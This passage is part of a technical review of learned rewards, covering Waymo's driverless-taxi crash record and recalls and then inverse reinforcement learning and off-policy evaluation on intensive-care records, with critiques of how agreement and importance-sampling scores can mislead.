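DriveIRL drove 6.9 filtered miles without an undesired event, which gives an upper bound of 3/6.9, or 0.43 events per mile. The true rate could therefore be as high as one event every 2.3 miles. The distance is too short to support any useful conclusion about crashes, which human drivers have perhaps once in hundreds of thousands of miles.

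Deaths are far rarer still. The US rate in 2024 was about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is lower, a fleet would need

n = 3 / (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

without a death. A single death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles. Safer human driving raises it too, so if the US rate fell to 1.0, the fleet would need 300 million miles without a death.

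The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but developers keep changing it. A release that has driven 16 million miles without a death could still have a death rate of up to 19 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate. Miles driven by earlier releases are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the changes did not affect safety.

### The record of driverless taxis

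Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest published record. By the end of June 2026, it had logged about 271 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

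For injuries of any severity, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes, or 841 fewer. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

Outside researchers found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) explains. Of the four cities studied, only Austin had a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, summarised in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are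 So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

The comparisons are limited because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also compared its data up to December 2025 with human crash rates on surface streets, so the results provide little evidence about freeways.

Empty taxis also complicate the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's taxis now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one occupant, so some of the fall in injuries would occur even if Waymo's cars crashed as often as people do. This can't explain most of the improvement, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went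 off also fell by 82%, and those depend less on whether a passenger is present.

### Recalls and investigations

A low crash rate can hide dangerous behaviour that rarely ends in a crash. Since December 2025, Waymo has filed at least five safety recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Because Waymo owns all its cars, these recalls involve correcting the software or restricting where the cars drive.

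| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moving off while a school bus still had its stop arm out | Software update in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads | Interim weather limits and map changes |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update in June 2026 |
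| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing | No final fix yet; freeway driving suspended |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update completed in November 2026 |

Two of the problems came back after a fix. Waymo finished updating its cars for construction zones on June 29, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9. None caused a collision or injury. In one incident, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, and the company then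 stopped freeway driving everywhere.

The school-bus fix may not have worked either. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separately investigating school-bus incidents in Austin and has not yet determined the cause.

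The two agencies are also investigating a crash near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001*, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a careful human driver would have slowed down earlier on a street with other children and a crossing guard.

Construction zones, stopped buses and emergency vehicles resemble the situations in which DriveIRL's operator had to take over. Engineers can leave such cases to the safety driver during a test, but a driverless taxi has to handle them itself.

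### Crediting or blaming one component

This record doesn't show whether learned rewards are safe. Waymo's recall filings describe what the cars did and sometimes which software behaviour caused it, but not whether the planner uses a reward inferred from human driving. Waymo's crash statistics measure the driving system as a whole.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account of the construction-zone recall, does suggest a faulty reward, but it leaves open a recognition failure as well. It attributes the problem to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Someone watching from the roadside couldn't tell which fault was responsible, because either can lead a car to enter a closed lane. Suppose that a planner's penalty is 3 for staying behind a hazard and 10 for entering a closed lane. If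 it estimates only a 20% chance that the lane is closed, the expected penalty for entering is 2, so it enters. A planner that puts that chance at 100%, but has a penalty of 2 instead of 10 for entering a closed lane, also enters.

The school-bus recall shows that a fault can arise from the way components interact. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The cars then classified themselves as blocking stopped school buses and moved off to clear the way, a problem the features had not caused before the release. The preference for not blocking a bus was reasonable as long as the predictions were right, much as a learned reward can work under one transition model and fail under another.

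When a fleet with a learned reward has few crashes, it is also hard to tell whether the reward is good or a filter is removing its worst choices. DriveIRL's collision rates with and without the filter show how large the filter's effect can be, but no taxi company has published a comparable test of its own fleet.

A company could give half its cars a different reward and compare the two groups' crashes, but the comparison could take years. Waymo's figures imply about 78 crashes with an airbag deployment in 271 million miles. If a new reward reduced that rate by 20%, each half of the fleet would have to drive about 1.2 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace the experiment would last 12 years. Detecting a reward that halved the crashes would take just over a year and a half, provided nothing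 else in the software changed.

Replaying recorded incidents with one component replaced is much quicker. As usual with replay, the other traffic can't react to the car, but the test could show whether a different reward would have kept a car out of a closed lane or whether the car had failed to recognise the closure. For now only the operators can run this test, because they hold the sensor logs and the old software versions.

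## Studies of hospital records

Researchers fit the reward to old hospital records and usually judge it by *agreement*, the share of decisions in held-out records where the resulting policy recommends what the clinician did. They can't test a learned reward on patients the way Motional tested one in a car, with a safety driver ready to take over.

### Weaning patients off a ventilator

Yu and colleagues took their ventilation and sedation records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They started with 8,860 adult admissions, removed patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or were not successfully discharged, and kept the 707 remaining admissions that involved propofol. They trained on 566 of these and tested on the other 141.

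Feature matching failed on these records. Yu and colleagues blamed the features, but *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) describes a more general obstacle. Feature matching requires the feature totals of every candidate policy. Abbeel and Ng could run each policy in a simulator, but researchers with fixed records have to estimate the totals from what clinicians did. If a candidate policy gives high doses where clinicians gave none, they have little data to estimate from. Lee and colleagues therefore start from a policy that already imitates the clinicians.

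Yu and colleagues switched to Bayesian IRL, using the recorded transitions to estimate the long-run return of each action under each set of weights they tried. The weights settled at these values:

| Term in the reward | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within the normal range | 0.26 |
| Sharp changes in vital signs (penalty) | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
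| Being off it without meeting the oxygen criteria (penalty) | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Going back on the ventilator (penalty) | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting time on the ventilator. To test the reward weights behind this conclusion, they compared the resulting policy with policies based on equal weights (about 0.14 each) and on three random sets of weights.

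| Weights | Agreement on both decisions | Ventilator | Sedative dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| Equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random, first set | 23.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Random, second set | 14.1% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Random, third set | 17.2% | 34.9% | 54.1% |

Equal weights predicted doctors' decisions almost as well as the learned weights, although doctors presumably don't value all seven terms equally. The learned weights were better by 0.4 percentage points, or about four decisions per patient out of more than a thousand. On sedation, one of the random sets did as well as the learned weights.

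The 99.7% agreement on ventilation is also less impressive than it looks. The test admissions average about 1,065 ten-minute steps. If a patient comes off the ventilator once in that time, a rule that always leaves the ventilator as it is would match 99.9% of the decisions without ever taking anyone off.

The random sets did much worse on ventilation, but that may not mean the weights matter. The first random set is only about half as far from equal weights as the learned set is. Yu and colleagues also report that learning with the random sets was slow and unstable, so the low scores may come from planners that never converged on a good policy.

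### Do the weights show what doctors want?

The weights would be hard to read as priorities even if the data determined them precisely. The vital-signs term is added to the reward every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, while the term for taking a patient off the ventilator is added only once. Weights of 0.26 and 0.18 therefore don't mean that doctors care slightly more about vital signs.

The text describes time on the ventilator, the term with the largest weight, as a penalty, but the published formula adds this term instead of subtracting it. If the researchers ran the formula as published, the learned reward rewards keeping patients on the ventilator. This may only be a misprint, but the agreement figures can't be used to tell whether it is.

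Yu and colleagues also labelled test patients' data "expert" if the patient needed the breathing tube only once and passed the breathing trials. The policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions for these patients and 63.4% for patients who needed the tube more than once. They attribute this gap to experts' rewards being harder to infer. However, equal weights produced almost the same gap, 44.4% against 62.8%, so it can't come from the learned reward. Sedation may be more predictable in patients who need the tube repeatedly. The labels are also doubtful, because a skilled doctor with very sick patients would often count as a non-expert.

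The study also claims that its weights can suggest new, effective treatment protocols. It reports agreement with clinicians, the algorithm's convergence and the importance of each input, but not patient outcomes under a new protocol. A policy that agrees with doctors half the time could make better or worse decisions than they do in the remaining cases.

### Equal agreement, opposite priorities

In a study of low blood pressure, two learned rewards matched clinicians' choices equally often but implied opposite goals. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) used 9,404 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Every two hours, the clinician chose one of four levels of intravenous fluid and one of four levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers predicted the patient's condition two hours after each possible choice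 and inferred a reward for that condition.

One version of the reward was linear, so a higher value of any given measurement was either always better or always worse. The other, called additive, gave each measurement its own curve, which could peak at a middle value. The linear reward matched 74.8% of clinicians' actions and the additive one 74.7%.

| Measurement | Linear reward favours | Additive reward favours |
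|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Lower | Higher, even around 200 |
| Consciousness | Deeper coma | Full consciousness |
| Lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen | Higher | Below about 2 |

Doctors treating low blood pressure do not aim to lower it further or deepen a coma. Chang and colleagues think the linear model, which cannot represent a healthy middle range, compensated by reversing the signs of the weights on related measurements. The additive reward fits medical guidelines better but also has errors, such as favouring a heart rate of 20.

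The two policies would also treat patients differently. The linear one prescribed only fluids, while the additive one gave higher doses of both treatments than clinicians did. They agreed with clinicians at similar rates largely because a training term pulled each policy towards a copy of the clinicians' behaviour. When the researchers removed this term from the additive version, agreement fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. Chang and colleagues warn that agreement does not show how good a learned reward is.

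Better evidence came from a simulator of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), where the researchers knew the true reward. When the true reward was nonlinear, the policy from the additive reward earned −0.89, close to the simulated expert's −0.88, while the policy from the linear reward earned −6.45. This shows that the form of the reward matters a lot, but the researchers had chosen a true reward of the additive form and used the simulator's exact transition model.

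The choice of measurements in the reward can matter as much as its form. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) applied Bayesian IRL to the records of 14,012 sepsis patients, again from MIMIC-III. They repeated the analysis with different measurements in the reward and used the records to estimate how many patients would have died under each resulting policy.

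| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Organ-failure scores | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All of the above | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own decisions | 14.5% |

The doctors and their decisions were the same throughout, so the range of nearly six percentage points comes mainly from what the researchers put in the reward. They included blood oxygen and clotting time because these best predicted death in a separate model, not because the doctors' behaviour showed that they were targeting these measures. The policy with the lowest estimate is therefore only partly based on goals inferred from the doctors' decisions. The estimates come from off-policy evaluation, which has its own weaknesses, and nobody treated a patient with any of these policies.

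### Information that never reached the database

Suppose a patient's measurements all indicate that the breathing tube can come out, but the doctor hears a weak cough and waits another day. If the database doesn't record coughs, the doctor appears to undervalue getting patients off the ventilator.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to estimate how much of this information may be missing. The researchers first fit an ordinary reward shared by all patients. They then hold it fixed and find the smallest adjustment for each patient that would make the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal. They tried this on 1,684 admissions for low blood pressure from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital. The shared reward matched 63.2% of treatment decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89.4%.

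That increase is weak evidence of missing information, because the method fits the adjustments to the same decisions it then explains. When the researchers hid every variable except the time, the adjusted version still matched 90.2% of the decisions. The size of the adjustments is more informative, averaging 13.7 with only the time available and 5.6 with all the recorded variables. In a cancer simulator, it also grew as the researchers hid more of the relevant variables.

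The method can't recover the missing cough. It also assumes the doctors decided well, so it treats a doctor's bad habits and private knowledge the same way.

Researchers can also give a model information that the doctor lacked. Yu and colleagues filled gaps between measurements by fitting a curve to each vital sign. If a blood test at noon shows a sudden change, such a curve can alter the estimate for 11 a.m., when the doctor had not yet seen the result.

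### Sicker patients get stronger drugs

The transition model has to predict the effect of each treatment, which is hard to learn from hospital records because doctors don't assign treatments at random. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by ten percentage points for everyone, from 60% to 50% in severe cases and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones. In the records, 46% of treated patients die, compared with 24% of untreated ones. A model that ignores severity would predict that the drug raises the risk of death, and IRL based on that model would have trouble explaining why doctors prescribe it.

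This distortion is called *confounding*. Chang and colleagues correct for it by giving each record the weight

P(action) / P(action | patient's history)

In the example, each treated mild patient counts as 0.5/0.1 = 5 patients and each treated severe patient as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Weighted mortality is then 30% with the drug and 40% without it, which is the correct difference.

In *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to correct for confounding. They studied antibiotic decisions for 6,631 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III. Their method matched 83.4% of the decisions, compared with 77.5% for a similar method without the correction. In a simulation with known weights, the uncorrected method got the trade-off roughly right on average, but its estimates varied much more from run to run than those of the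 corrected method.

The two corrections require records of everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. If nobody had recorded severity in the drug example, reweighting could not correct the estimate. The corrections also require that doctors sometimes choose each treatment for each kind of patient. If no mild patients had received the drug, there would be no such patients to count five times.

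### The patient's history

A doctor may start antibiotics for a patient who was well yesterday and now has a temperature of 38.2°C, but plan to stop them for a patient whose temperature has fallen from 40°C to 38.2°C. If the state contains only the current temperature, the doctor seems to be choosing at random.

Bica and colleagues tested how much the patient's history matters by running their uncorrected method with and without it. Agreement on antibiotics was 77.5% with history and 70.1% without. In their simulation, the version without history failed to recover the doctor's true trade-off between tumour size and side effects. Adding history is therefore one of the better-supported remedies, at least when doctors respond to trends.

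Doctors' goals can also change during a stay. They may focus on raising a patient's blood pressure in the first few hours, and later worry more about the side effects of the drugs that raised it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) splits each stay into periods and allows the reward to differ between them. On three sets of hospital records, this method outperformed the other imitation and IRL methods tested. Some apparent changes in goals could still come from missing information, such as a scan result that arrived halfway through the stay.

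### Full wards and missing deaths

The bed shortages that Yu and colleagues blamed for the failure of feature matching can distort any kind of IRL. Suppose a doctor keeps a borderline patient in intensive care for an extra night 80% of the time when beds are free, but only 30% of the time when the unit is full. If the unit is full two nights in three, the doctor keeps such patients 47% of the time overall. With β set to 1, an analyst who knows nothing about the beds infers that the extra night is worth −0.13. The doctor's choices on nights with free beds, the only nights that reveal their medical judgement, imply a value of +1.39. A planner using the inferred reward would move every such patient out, even from a half-empty unit.

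Yu and colleagues' 13 state variables do not include bed occupancy or staffing. Researchers could add both to the state, give them their own terms in the reward, and drop those terms when planning treatment.

Leaving out patients who died causes a different problem. Suppose doctors take 100 patients off the ventilator early, of whom 20 die, and another 100 late, of whom 5 die. With the deaths removed, the records show 80 early removals and 95 late ones, all successful. A transition model trained on these records predicts no deaths after early removal, so penalising death in the reward, however heavily, would not make a planner avoid it. Yu and colleagues reasonably wanted to exclude deaths unrelated to ventilation or sedation, but their filter also removed any deaths that poor ventilation decisions caused.

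The obvious remedy is to keep the records of patients who died. Yu and Huang's sepsis data included 2,032 deaths, and Islam developed a method that learns from failures by comparing them with successes.

### One hospital in Boston

The four MIMIC-III studies and the MIMIC-IV study all used records from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 machine-learning studies in intensive care and found that 65 also used data from a single centre.

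A reward fitted to decisions made in Boston may reflect local protocols, equipment and staffing. Yu and colleagues built the terms of their reward from a Pennsylvania hospital's guidelines but fitted the weights to decisions made in Boston, which added a further mismatch. Yu and Huang based part of their reward on sepsis criteria published in 2016, although their records ended in 2012.

Testing a reward at a second hospital would reveal some of these problems. If agreement fell, researchers would still have to find out whether the doctors there had different goals, different patients or fewer nurses.

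### Clinicians who make mistakes

A doctor may leave a sedative at last night's dose because nobody has had time to review it. From that record, IRL would infer a preference for heavy sedation. One remedy is to rank the records by quality and give the better ones more weight in training. A study by Islam found that adding poor demonstrations without ranking them made the learned policies worse, while ranking them made the extra data useful.

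However, outcomes are an unreliable measure of the quality of care. A patient may die after excellent care or recover after a dangerous overdose. Even when the care was poor, only one decision among hundreds may have been bad. Islam's later method assigns credit and blame to individual decisions and gives more weight to those on which expert and non-expert behaviour differ. It did better than earlier methods on three sets of hospital records and one set of student data. Islam's live test of a learned policy took place in a classroom, so there is no comparable evidence about patients.

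### Describing practice without prescribing it

Bica and colleagues make a more modest claim for learned rewards. They offer the weights as a description of how doctors behave in effect, without assuming that doctors calculate a weighted sum of outcomes. Hospitals could use the weights to audit decisions and find differences in practice. In the antibiotic study, temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, and doctors use both to decide whether an infection needs treating. If another hospital's doctors seemed to ignore temperature, someone could ask them why.

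Several of the problems above matter less when the goal is to describe practice. A description should reflect the effect of bed shortages, even though a treatment policy should not copy it. A reward that a doctor can read also makes some errors easy to spot, such as the linear reward's preference for coma. But a description can still be false, and Chang and colleagues' linear reward described doctors' decisions as accurately as the additive one by the usual measure.

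Hospitals can find variation in treatment from a record of what doctors did, without a reward. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) looked for a small number of situations in which clinicians treat low blood pressure very differently, then traced the effects of those choices. A learned reward might help explain the differences, but the explanation would need checking with the doctors concerned.

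### Asking clinicians and patients

Doctors can say that they moved a patient because the ward was full, whereas IRL can only infer such reasons. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, recommends designing rewards with clinicians from the start. It warns that a badly chosen reward could, for example, favour early discharge over patient safety.

Even the IRL studies depended on input from clinicians. Yu and colleagues took the terms and thresholds of their reward from clinicians' guidelines and used IRL only to set the weights, which made almost no difference to agreement. Chang and colleagues compared their results with a reward that clinicians had designed for mean blood pressure and lactate. The additive reward had a similar shape, rising once mean pressure passed 65 and falling after 100. This similarity is better evidence for the additive reward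 than its 74.7% agreement.

Patients' goals are harder to find in treatment records, because the records mostly show what doctors chose. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* criticises clinical IRL for inferring a single, implicit goal from providers' behaviour. It describes other methods that use patients' survey answers to weigh survival against quality of life. *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye, 2024) applies IRL to patients themselves to study telehealth use in outpatient clinics.

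PiPrO combines the views of a community and its physicians using a single learned weight. In simulation, the weight shifted towards physicians when the community's answers were noisy, and towards the community when the physicians' answers were biased. This makes sense if both groups are estimating the same fact, but less sense if they want different things, since a patient who answers inconsistently still has a right to a say in the treatment.

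Asking patients and doctors directly also has weaknesses. Sedated patients can't answer, and doctors may recite the guideline rather than describe what they do. Few people can say how many hours on a ventilator are worth a 1% lower risk of reintubation, though comparisons are easier to make. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* learns from comparisons between patients' courses of treatment, so it doesn't have to assume that the recorded care was expert.

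To choose between rewards that fit the records equally well, researchers could, for example, describe two patients who are alike except that one is awake and the other is in a deep coma, and ask a doctor which outcome is better. The answer would rule out Chang and colleagues' linear reward, even though measuring agreement with clinicians over 9,404 intensive-care stays did not.

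## Judging treatment policies before and at the bedside

Even a reward that doctors endorse can produce a harmful policy if the transition model is wrong. Researchers can't start by testing the policy on patients, so they first use old records to estimate how patients would have fared under it, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. The calculation is the same for inferred and hand-written rewards, and most published evidence comes from policies with hand-written ones.

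### Reweighting old records

Records show outcomes only for the treatments that doctors gave. *Importance sampling* therefore gives more weight to patients who happened to receive what the new policy would have recommended. Let π_b(a | s) be the probability that doctors choose treatment a for a patient in state s, and π_e(a | s) the probability that the new policy does. A patient's weight is the product of one ratio per decision:

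w = [π_e(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_e(a₂ | s₂) / π_b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

If Gᵢ is the return in patient i's record and there are n patients, the estimated value of the new policy is

V_IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

This gives the right answer with correct probabilities and enough patients, but it can require an enormous number of patients. Suppose a fixed policy recommends one treatment at each of ten steps, and doctors choose that treatment half the time. The chance that a patient's treatment matched the policy at every step is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Each patient whose treatment matched gets a weight of 1,024, and everyone else gets zero. If six of 5,000 patients matched and five of those six survived, then counting survival as 1 and death as 0 gives an estimated survival rate of 5 × 1,024 / 5,000, or 102%.

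*Weighted importance sampling* avoids such impossible answers by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V_WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The estimate is now five out of six, or 83%. This version is slightly biased in small samples, but it varies much less. It is still based on six people, and one more death among them would have lowered it to 67%.

The effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², is a common measure of how much information is left, and it is 6 in this example. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a random treatment policy had an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 patients. One patient carried about 99% of the total weight, so the estimate depended almost entirely on that patient's outcome.

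Learned policies have the same problem. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on sepsis records and tested it on 3,855 other patients. On average, only 25 of them had received every treatment the policy recommended. Their records averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general, so the policy's score came from people with unusually short stays. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action was scored on only 167 patients.

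### Adding a model's predictions

*Doubly robust* estimates fill the gaps with a model that predicts each patient's return. They work backwards from the last decision:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [r_t + γV_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here V̂ is the predicted return under the new policy, and Q̂ is the predicted return if the patient gets the recorded treatment now and the new policy's treatments afterwards. ρ_t is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that decision. The term in brackets measures how much better or worse the record turned out than the model predicted.

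Suppose the model predicts that 80% of patients would survive if given a drug. Doctors gave it to 50 of 100 patients, chosen at random, and 35 of the 50 survived, compared with the 40 the model predicted. For a policy that gives everyone the drug, the ratio is 2 for treated patients, so the correction is 2 × (35 − 40) / 100, or −10 percentage points. The estimate falls from 80% to 70%, the survival rate among the treated patients.

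The name reflects a guarantee that, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices are right. The guarantee is less helpful in a long illness, because once the doctor departs from a fixed policy, the ratio is zero and the estimate from that point on is the model's prediction. In the ten-step example, half the patients provide no correction.

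Such predictions can be far too optimistic. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the estimated value of the policy learned by Gottesman and colleagues' model was about 70. Because of discounting, a policy that saved everyone without shortening their stays would have scored only about 50, and the doctors scored about 30. For their inferred sepsis rewards, Yu and Huang designed another estimator, which compares each prediction with the average of the earlier ones. They proved that it varies less than the doubly robust estimate, but it too depends on the model and can't supply outcomes for treatments nobody received.

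### Beating doctors by doing nothing

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis patients, with a hand-written reward of +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying. Its estimated value was well above the doctors'. But Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs also outscored the doctors in most of the published runs.

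It's hard to believe that withholding both treatments from everyone with sepsis would save lives. The policy scores well because the evaluation counts only patients who received neither treatment. Suppose doctors leave 100 mildly ill patients untreated and 95 survive, while they treat 100 severely ill patients and 60 survive. The doctors' survival rate is 77.5%, but the no-treatment policy scores 95% because only the mildly ill patients count. Jeter and colleagues argue that a learned policy can raise its score in the same way by recommending different treatment from the doctors' for patients who are likely to die.

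They also rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published description. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch while the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. This is a single example, and the rebuilt version used sicker patients and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones, so the original might have acted differently. *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, later described the original work in more detail, after several reviews of it had been published.

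The problem affects more than one system. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran 17,550 evaluations of ten sepsis policies, using three hand-written rewards. The doctors' recorded care scored −4.39 with a reward based on an early-warning score. Under the same reward, random doses scored −3.84 by weighted importance sampling, and a crude rule called the weight policy scored highest, at −3.78. Giving everyone the maximum dose of both drugs came second by the doubly robust estimate. Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers should always include such naive policies, because an evaluation method that ranks them above doctors is probably unreliable.

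In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which covers herbal prescriptions, always intensifying treatment had an estimated value of 0.864, compared with 0.552 for the learned policy. The learned policy also took the burden of treatment into account, which partly explains its lower score. The doctors scored 0.063 and random choices 0.061. The study treats the gap between the doctors and the learned policy as room for improvement, but the estimates are weak evidence for that because doctors and random choices score almost the same.

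### Limits inferred from sepsis records

Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, tried to infer what doctors avoid. An earlier learned policy recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for doctors. It also changed the dose by more than 0.75 from one step to the next 21% of the time. Doctors rarely make such large changes, which can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure.

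Their model, the Constraint Transformer, reads a patient's treatment history and gives it a cost, which should be high when the treatment is unsafe. They used 14,313 patients from MIMIC-III for training and 6,275 for validation. The method works as follows:

1. Train a separate model to continue a patient's record by predicting the next doses, measurements and reward.
2. Ask that model for a very high total reward, so that it generates aggressive treatment, and label the results as violations.
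3. Train the Constraint Transformer to give the generated histories a high cost and the real ones a low cost.
4. Train a policy to maximise a hand-written reward, based on an organ-failure score, while keeping the total cost below a limit.

Constraint inference normally treats an attractive option as forbidden when a demonstrator passes it up. This version treats a history as a violation because a model generated it, whether or not it would have harmed anyone. If the model generated better care than the doctors gave, the method would learn to penalise that too.

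Fang and colleagues found that patients with higher costs died more often, and took this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of treatment. The cost could equally reflect how ill the patients were. It also rises with lactate and organ-failure scores, which are high in very sick patients even when their care is excellent.

The final policy never recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.11. Fang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range, so even the policy's highest dose was near the bottom of it. They criticise a policy with hand-written limits as too conservative because it gave almost no vasopressor, and describe their own as more appropriate. Their policy is less extreme, but neither policy would give 0.3 to a patient who needed it.

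### Three measures, opposite rankings

The researchers compared their policy with nine others, and the table shows six of the ten. Higher is better in the first two columns. The last column shows the typical difference between a policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors'.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust | Vasopressor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint Transformer | −3.51 | −3.08 | 1.13 |
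| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.30 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.89 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.32 |

Of the ten policies, the Constraint Transformer's ranks first by weighted importance sampling and last by the other two measures. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference between its vasopressor doses and the doctors' to caution, but its fluid doses were the closest of the ten to the doctors'.

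The no-drugs policy has an error of 0.32. A policy that never gives a dose above 0.11 can differ from it by at most 0.11, so its error should be no more than 0.43 if the researchers measured both policies on the same patients in the same units. Caution therefore can't explain the reported error of 1.13, and the reported doses or errors must be inconsistent.

The first-place result of −3.51 is also doubtful because it may not be comparable with the other nine. Those nine match the results Luo and colleagues published for their early-warning reward. Fang and colleagues say they used the same reward for every policy, but the only sepsis reward they define uses a different score, and they may have used that reward for their own policy. Their table also omits the doctors' result of −4.39, which would have shown that random doses beat doctors on this measure.

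They ran a similar comparison for ventilator settings and reported that their policy scored best by weighted importance sampling, at 0.86. But their table lists 1.01 for a policy that always uses the maximum settings.

### A survival score that favours withholding treatment

Fang and colleagues also devised a score based on survival:

1. Pick equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died.
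2. For each patient, subtract the doctor's dose from the policy's dose.
3. Sort the patients by this difference, smallest first.
4. Take the first half of the list and report the percentage who survived.

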